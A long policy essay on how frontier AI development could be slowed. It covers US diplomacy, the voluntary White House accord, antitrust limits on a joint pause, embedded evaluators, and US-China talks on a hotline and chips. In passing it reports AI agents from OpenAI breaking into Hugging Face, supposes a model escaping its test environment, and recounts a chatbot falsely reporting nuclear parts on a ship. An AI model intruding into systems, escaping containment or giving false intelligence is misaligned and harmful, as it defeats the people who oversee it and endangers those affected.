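At the international AI summit France hosted in Paris in February 2025, the US delegation refused to sign the only joint statement. Washington had also stopped some of its key AI policy staff from attending, including one who had planned a panel there. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, describes both decisions in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (2025). Knight agrees with Vice President Vance that the United States should lead in AI, but fears that the delegation's conduct made allies expect isolation and abandonment. The refusal to sign is weak evidence by itself, because Britain refused too.

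The events that followed are stronger evidence against Washington as host. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, 31 of them within the UN system. They included the UN's climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992, and a forum that helps countries build their cyber defences. The US exit from the World Health Organization took effect two weeks later. In February the United States was one of two countries to vote against the membership of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. In September the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China joined them (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

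The USTR speech presents this reluctance as a long American tradition: "we do not subordinate U.S. sovereignty to any other authority". Its examples are the International Criminal Court, the law of the sea and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact. US presidents signed the court's founding statute in 2000 and the trade pact in 2016, but their successors backed out. A prospective partner may well find such reversals more discouraging than a plain refusal.

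Distrust of American limits could make pacing harder by adding competitors. According to the Korean news site iNews24, President Macron of France said at the UN that nobody wanted to be a vassal of great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and compute to build an advanced open-source model. He also wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves instead of relying on "a handful of private actors". If distrustful governments fund their own frontier developers, a host in Washington will have more parties to bring in and less authority over them.

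The same USTR speech offers a good counter-example, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, after a long debate about its inspections, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. That was eleven years after its extended deadline, but presidents of both parties kept the work going. So the United States can accept intrusive inspection and carry out a costly promise over decades. But its armed forces no longer had much use for chemical weapons, whereas they want better AI.

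A second reply is that Washington does not need everyone's trust. OpenAI must obey US law whether or not France approves. Outside the United States, the governments that matter most are China's and those of the few places that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their export controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American pressure. This reply is reasonable for a deal that lasts a few years, but less so as other countries build up their own computing power.

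### A competitor and a military customer

Washington would be hosting an agreement to slow a race in which it competes. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in the council's *The AI Trilemma* (2026) that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. Pacing would help calm the public but somewhat hinder the other two goals, so Washington would face constant pressure to loosen the limits or shape them in its own favour.

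The choice of pacing rule can favor one country over another. Suppose the United States leads China by six months at the current pace. If both countries halve their speed, China needs twelve months to reach today's American level, so the American lead doubles in calendar time. If both agree to stop at a fixed level that the United States has already reached, China catches up in six months and the lead disappears. Either rule could pass for equal treatment, so Beijing would have good reason to object if Washington alone chose between them.

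The military's demand for frontier AI also creates a conflict inside the US government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which Roytburg calls a rare step. Given that response, the Pentagon would probably ask for an exemption from any limit on building models. If it got one, a military project could become the easiest route to a breakout.

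However, competitors have policed each other before. The SALT agreements had no neutral referee. The United States and the Soviet Union each counted the other's missiles by satellite, and because they were rivals, both had a motive to count carefully. The same could work for AI if each side could inspect the other on equal terms.

Congress can separate the conflicting roles at home, as it did in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict today. Fist and colleagues want it to lead on frontier AI, but since 2025 it has also run a programme to promote exports of American AI. The conflict of interest is therefore a strong reason not to let Washington judge whether both countries have kept a deal, or to give Commerce the power to block models until its promotional work has moved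 elsewhere. But it does little to weaken the case for Washington binding its own companies, which no other government could do as well.

### The view that no government should have this power

Some opponents would object to any host with legal power over the speed of research. They fear that officials would abuse that power, or that using it would let China take the lead.

Much of the resistance on the American right reflects a fear of abuse. Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reports that Vance compared the excitement over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to the pandemic. Trump's own conduct is better evidence for the fear. After Amodei's September essay, he wrote that his administration already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and singled out Amodei. A president who could block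 training runs could delay a critic's model for a few months and readily approve an ally's, which might decide who wins a close race.

But Trump was describing powers that already exist. The administration needed no pacing law to ban Anthropic's models in June or to label the company a risk. Rejecting such a law would leave those powers in place, with few published criteria for using them on AI. A pacing law could require officials to give reasons and let companies appeal to a court. It would reduce the scope for abuse only if it also restricted the existing powers, since otherwise it would add to the powers a president could use.

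The risk of abuse also depends on the type of limit. Officials have far more discretion if they can block individual models as unacceptably risky than if every frontier company faces the same 60-day waiting period. This is a reason to prefer a uniform speed limit to licensing. But a fixed rule is slow to revise, and an agency with enough discretion to keep up with the technology also has enough to favour some companies over others.

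The argument about China depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Speaker Johnson said that losing America's edge "would be a national security threat", and the United States would very likely lose that edge if it alone slowed down for a long time. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would preserve part of it.

Trump went further and suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. That is harder to accept, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an American company while the United States was ahead. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its safety risks, argued that the United States and China should both slow down because continuing the race "could be equally dangerous".

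### What a new president could change

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor might be far more willing to host an agreement. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has called for action "so that we can slow down". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Basu found that Democrats have no agreed plan, but the refusal to consider any limit comes largely from this administration.

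The Senate would remain an obstacle. It voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. Two years later it rejected a nuclear test ban treaty that President Clinton had signed. It would probably also reject a pacing treaty that seemed easier on China.

Presidents before Trump also withdrew from international agreements. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement within weeks of taking office, but he did not return to Open Skies and failed to revive the Iran deal. A new president could just as quickly rejoin many of the bodies that Trump has left, but other governments would still remember that the United States had left the Paris Agreement twice.

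Both parties also see China as a rival. The Biden administration imposed the first sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies.

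## The case for leaving it to the companies

If the US government won't host a pacing agreement, or can't promise that one will last, the companies could pace themselves. They know more about their models than any official does, and staff who see something alarming in a training run can stop it the same day. They can also change position quickly. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Companies can also miss what their own models are doing, as when OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

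Dario Amodei thinks good practice spreads between companies without any agreement, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, Amodei writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. This probably works for practices that require little sacrifice. He admits that the approach works better for the company in the lead, so a company that slowed down enough to lose its lead would also lose some of its influence.

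David Sacks, the presidential adviser, puts the whole responsibility for safety on developers. He also thinks the fears are overblown, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that "this is becoming a panic". His advice to stop waiting for "anyone else's permission" applies to permission from Beijing as much as from Washington. An international agreement needs willing governments, a text and a means of verification, while a company can lengthen its own safety tests this week. That is a good reason for companies to start before a treaty exists, but it doesn't explain how a company could sustain the delay once it became expensive.

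Sacks relies on product liability to keep companies careful, but liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's owners can expect to lose at most $5 billion.

### The White House Accord

The companies' main joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

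It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not break into other systems.
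2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text leaves room for legislation with the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

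The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. TechSpot (2026), in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Sam Altman, whose company signed the accord, called it "much better than nothing" but said more would be needed, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*.

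The accord is a fairly sensible safety-management agreement, but none of its four layers limits pace. They include no cap on compute, no waiting period and no capability threshold at which training must stop, so a company could follow all four and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The regular meetings are the part most likely to lead to a pacing agreement, but they are also where the companies would face antitrust problems.

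### Evaluators and bank supervisors

In September Anthropic promised, without waiting for its rivals, to work with embedded evaluators, and by late November it had begun. The accord calls for an auditor to assess a company's controls, whereas embedded evaluators have roughly an employee's access. Amodei therefore overstates the similarity when he writes that the accord "advocated similar steps".

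That access matters for pacing because it can reassure one company that another is holding back. An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm to OpenAI that Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait before using a new model in research, without revealing any of Anthropic's secrets.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors works well for access. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks to see internal records and talk to staff. But these examiners work for agencies that can fine a bank, remove its executives or restrict its business. In February 2018, after staff at Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted the cap in June 2025, after judging that the bank had fixed its controls. A pacing regulator would impose similar limits on AI companies, which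 no evaluator at Anthropic could do.

Dave Karpf objects that monitoring doesn't work without such penalties. He expects the relationship between evaluators and AI companies to be closer to that between Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose books the accounting firm approved before it collapsed in 2001. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator paid a fifth of that would earn $80,000 for similar work at a neighbouring desk. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

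The most serious of these problems is that Anthropic can revoke the evaluators' access. Someone else could pay them properly, but a company that can expel its inspectors can do so just when their findings start to matter. A fixed-term contract would help, as would a promise to announce any expulsion publicly.

Penalties don't guarantee good supervision either. The Federal Reserve's examiners identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review found that they had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. Karpf is right that evaluators need legal force behind them, but they would also need to be willing to use it.

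Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would rather have regulators hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who argues that the agency could enforce the law much more aggressively.

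### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

A company can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, but, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, rivals that agree to slow down together risk violating it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to fix prices or limit output ordinarily fall into this group, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

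A court might apply the rule of reason anyway, because frontier AI is unusual. The companies would then have to show that safety counts as a justification, and the main precedent is against them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public and the engineers could not ask a court to exempt their industry from that decision.

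Losing an antitrust case would be expensive, because successful plaintiffs collect three times their damages and each company in a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government doesn't object to the agreement. Felstead warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the risk of scrutiny may deter companies even from cooperation that is clearly beneficial.

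The terms that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for leaving, would also prove that an agreement exists. The table's first two columns follow Felstead's analysis, and the last is a judgement about how well each design would hold.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Hold on a company that wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure only |
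| Each contracts separately with a shared auditor, which triggers pauses | Medium, because one company's failed test holds back another's product | Moderate, if the contracts are lawful |
| All sign a joint pausing agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | Weak if illegal, because courts would not enforce it |
| A statute requires all of them to stop at set thresholds | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Strong |

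Four paying AI subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. They filed the suit in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that a slowdown would give them less for their money. They accept that each company may slow down by itself. They cite the executives' public replies to Amodei as evidence of a deal, along with the July letter, in which employees had described the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

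The evidence of an agreement looks thin. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals often act alike for their own reasons. Three rival executives publicly supported Amodei's essay, but that doesn't amount to an agreement. If the companies adopted a common limit, the next plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

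### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Companies then asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), meaning that the exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, though, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down would need either an exemption for a private deal or a law that made the deal unnecessary, and might sensibly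 ask for both.

Congress has considered something much narrower. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a limited exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A July bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would cover sharing threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). It would let one lab warn another about an attack, but it wouldn't let them agree on how fast to develop AI. Felstead similarly suggested in Lawfare that Congress could create safe harbours for safety work or copy the exemption that already covers cybersecurity information.

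In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) oppose the exemption and call the companies' request "a ruse". They propose instead a structure for safety talks that would serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". This approach is appealing because it separates talking about safety from agreeing to hold back products. Labs could compare test methods or report how a model escaped without discussing when anyone will release the next one. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that the companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. But talks that exclude release dates and training schedules can't produce a pacing agreement.

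Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also reject an exemption. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Many of the experts would prefer guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The agencies can give guidance quickly when they want to. In March 2020 they promised to answer companies working together on COVID-19 within seven days.

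A letter would settle less than these experts imply, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. A government-sponsored agreement under the Defense Production Act would protect companies better, since it gives them a defence in court. Sacks also opposes the waiver that would let the companies slow down together, so they can safely follow his advice only by slowing down separately, which is the kind of slowdown they are least likely to sustain.

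### One defector, or one company that never joins

Suppose the companies obtained legal clearance and the five leading developers that signed the accord agreed on a common limit. If each had a 95% chance of keeping to the limit in any quarter, and they decided independently, the chance that all five kept to it would be 77% for the first quarter (0.95 to the fifth power) and 36% for a full year. These odds are illustrative, and in practice the decisions would not be independent, because the companies watch each other. Visible compliance would encourage the rest to stay, but one departure would probably lead others to leave.

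A company that never joins does less damage at first. If it is six months behind and keeps working at full speed while the members work at half speed, it catches up after twelve months. A company three months behind catches up in six. SSI and Thinking Machines, two of the seven leading US developers listed by the Institute for Progress, have not signed the accord, and neither has any Chinese company. A voluntary agreement could therefore last for some months with a company outside it, but probably not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

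Cartels offer some evidence because they are also agreements among rivals to hold back, usually without a court to enforce them. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research in 2006 and found that some cartels last many years, and that cheating was a smaller problem than new entrants and the need to renegotiate when conditions changed. Both of those larger problems would be severe in AI, where a pacing agreement would need frequent revision and the outsiders include well-funded companies in another country.

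If one company broke the agreement, the only real way the others could punish it would be to start racing again. That threat can hold an agreement together when everyone expects to be competing for years. It weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because a company that expects to pull permanently ahead within a few months has little to fear from how its rivals respond.

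## The case for a bargain between Washington and Beijing

An agreement among American companies, even one backed by US law, would leave out DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the other Chinese developers. Some people, including Dean Ball of OpenAI, argue that the US and Chinese governments are enough to start with and that other countries would follow. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, makes a similar case for talks on extreme risks, in which the two countries would "build the foundation for everyone else".

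Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. Together they had about 90% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a count of 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover nearly the whole frontier, with fewer interests to reconcile than at a conference of 190 governments.

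Other countries have followed such deals before, though not always the ones that mattered most. In November 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced targets for their countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and thirteen months later nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement. But each country could choose its own target, so joining required little of them. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and dozens of countries signed it the next year. France and China, which already had the bomb, did not join until 1992. In AI, the countries closest to building their own frontier models would give up the most by joining. A deal between two states would probably work for a few years and then need more members.

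### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks, agreed in November 2023 and held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, achieved little. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results "modest". According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both delegations for being drawn from diplomatic and White House staff who lacked the technical capacity and the authority to deal with frontier models. The accounts differ on how expert the Americans were, but both suggest that the choice of delegates was a problem.

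In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then let the two governments' dialogue on AI lapse.

Anthropic's Mythos model helped to revive the case for a bargain. In April 2026 the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in mid-May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep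 powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments could easily accept this aim because it restrains neither of them.

Bessent led the preparations because the dialogue had grown out of his trade negotiations. Quartz (2026) reported that by July China wanted technical talks rather than political ones, the reverse of its approach in Geneva. But Bessent did not want a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

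Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi's state visit on 23–25 September produced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but it puts no limit on how fast companies build AI.

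### What the two governments have agreed

The AI passages in the two September statements are nearly identical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the same two items with "AI" in place of "SI". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House claimed that both sides had agreed to adopt "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement never uses it. The White House promised the next exchange "by November",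 while Beijing promised it "in November".

The White House uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use it in a much narrower sense. This difference would matter especially in a pacing agreement, because a limit on "superintelligence" could cover every model in use today or none.

Shortly before the New York talks, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, proposed five results for September. It wanted the two governments to start discussing pacing explicitly. The table compares its proposals with what the governments had announced by late November.

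| Proposal | Achieved? |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Yes in principle, but without published rules for its use |
| A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require steps to pace AI | No |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | Partly: a regular dialogue with a date, but about risks and benefits in general |
| A joint declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and control | No, though Bessent expected to exchange testing methods |
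| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control and possible pacing | No: the AI passages of the separate statements mention neither |

Washington and Beijing have agreed to communicate. But even if Beijing told Washington within an hour that a Chinese model had escaped from its test environment, neither government would be committed to slowing anything down in response. They have begun the first of a host's five jobs, convening the parties, but have not started the other four, which a pacing agreement also needs.

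The talks could still prepare for limits. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent planned an exchange of testing methods. This exchange might help the two sides recognise a dangerous capability in the same way, which any shared checkpoint would require. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

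### Chips as a bargaining issue

Access to chips is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer. In May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, or some 750,000 in total. Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May, when Fudan University published an analysis that attributes the delay partly to American conditions. The US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes China worry about tampering. Chinese buyers also have a growing alternative, since domestic products made up more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025.

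Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on chips in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Fudan University considers chips the most practical test of both sides' sincerity. Singer rejects such a deal, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks. According to Wang's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer kept them off the September agenda.

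The main difficulty with the trade is that China could abandon overnight a promise to slow down, whereas the United States could not take back chips already running in Chinese data centres. Those chips would also help China advance faster if it broke its promise. Washington could reduce the risk by releasing them in small batches, each after inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping its limits. It could also offer only to stop tightening its controls on chip exports. But if the talks exclude chips, Beijing has little reason to accept limits other than its own fear of the technology.

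The offer also loses value as Chinese chips improve, and American policy has recently moved towards more restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new US curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper arguing for tighter controls. Chinese officials therefore know Anthropic, one of the leading advocates of a slowdown, as arguing for holding China back.

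### Copied models and open models

American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A White House memorandum issued before the May summit alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, according to Wang. The dispute has not prevented dialogue, since China still attended the New York talks.

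If the accusation is right, it weakens Bessent's case against pausing. Developers who rely heavily on copying American models could catch up if American progress slowed, but they would struggle to get far ahead. His objection becomes stronger the more Chinese companies can do without copying.

Openly released models are a harder problem. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Neither government can recall such a model or see who is using it. Amodei's waiting period would be almost impossible to enforce once the weights were public. Limits on training could still work, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than most users have.

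MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also encourages open models at home. There may still be some room for agreement. Quartz reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to their most capable models. When he launched a new China-led AI organisation, Xi called for keeping AI "always under human control".

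### Hotlines that nobody answers

Earlier channels between the two countries have failed when Washington most wanted them. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, senior Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for hours. In August 2022, Beijing suspended several military channels over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Beijing tends to withhold contact to show displeasure, so a hotline may go silent in the crises it is meant for.

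Wang recounts a case from the spring of 2026, which CNN reported two days before the New York talks. An American military analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst spotted the error. A phone call could prevent a clash in a case like this if someone in Beijing answered it.

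The new channel still lacks basic rules. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After speaking to people on the Chinese negotiating side, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the two countries should settle. Its list, as carried in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, included which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. A duty to report, with consequences for failing to, would be closer to a pacing agreement than anything Bessent has described. But governments can report only incidents they know about, and OpenAI was slow to recognise the Hugging Face intrusion as its own.

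### Overlapping agencies

Even if both presidents wanted limits, neither has an agency that could administer them. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand frontier models best have little power over them and the officials with power can't evaluate them. The table, based on its account, shows how each government divides the work.

| Task | United States | China |
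|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISI, Energy Department | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Judge security risks | National Security Agency, cyber agencies | Ministries of state security and public security |
| Manage the industry | Commerce Department | Industry ministry, national planning commission |
| Negotiate | Treasury, State Department | Vice Premier He Lifeng, foreign ministry |
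| Decide | President | Xi and the party leadership |

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and has traditionally played little part in AI policy. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although several of its members do. He Lifeng runs trade negotiations with Washington but does not control the security services or the armed forces, and both would have to consent to a serious limit on training.

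The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several narrow arrangements instead of one treaty. The first would cover cybersecurity and biological misuse. Recursive self-improvement and loss of control, the risks that pacing mainly addresses, would be covered only in the most optimistic case. The presidents can move faster when they want to, since they agreed to talk in May and agreed on an incident channel in September. But an incident channel requires far less of the agencies in the table than a limit on training would.

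### How Beijing reads American motives

Chinese commentators often suspect that Washington wants to preserve its lead. Asia Times (2026) quotes a July commentary in *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which argued that the United States no longer expected to defeat China outright and was trying to keep its lead for as long as possible. The columnist Chen Xia predicted that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no concessions on chips. Chen also thought Trump was courting Beijing for the midterm elections and would return to containment afterwards.

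Chen's forecast for September was largely right. New chip curbs followed in November, but Washington has alternately tightened and loosened its controls under this administration, so the new curbs are weak evidence about Trump's motives.

Fudan University supports the dialogue but points to Bessent's comment that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". It also notes his wish to put "U.S. values" into common rules and spread them to the world. After hearing those remarks, someone in Beijing could easily see a proposal to slow down as an attempt to freeze the American lead.

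Before the September talks, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies, for example through outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, because Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June and Illinois will require audits from 2028. This seems too generous while the federal framework for reviewing new models remains voluntary and secret. A law like the one Amodei proposes would meet that condition much better, so passing one could help bring about a deal with Beijing.

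China's leaders may also have their own reasons to want limits. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI causing chaos across the country would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It suspects that China's leaders worry more about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model than about Chinese labs, which they believe they control. If so, both governments might prefer joint restraint to winning the race, as in the assurance game. But this view of what China's leaders want is inferred from the party's interests. Xi has called for human control of AI, which is different from calling for slower development.

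### Negotiated limits or parallel restraint

Supporters of talks disagree about whether the two governments should bargain. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think such agreements are unrealistic for now. They want each side to share what it knows about risks and take the precautions it thinks sensible, without asking for anything in return. They cite the Lima understanding as a model, because each president already thought humans should control nuclear weapons.

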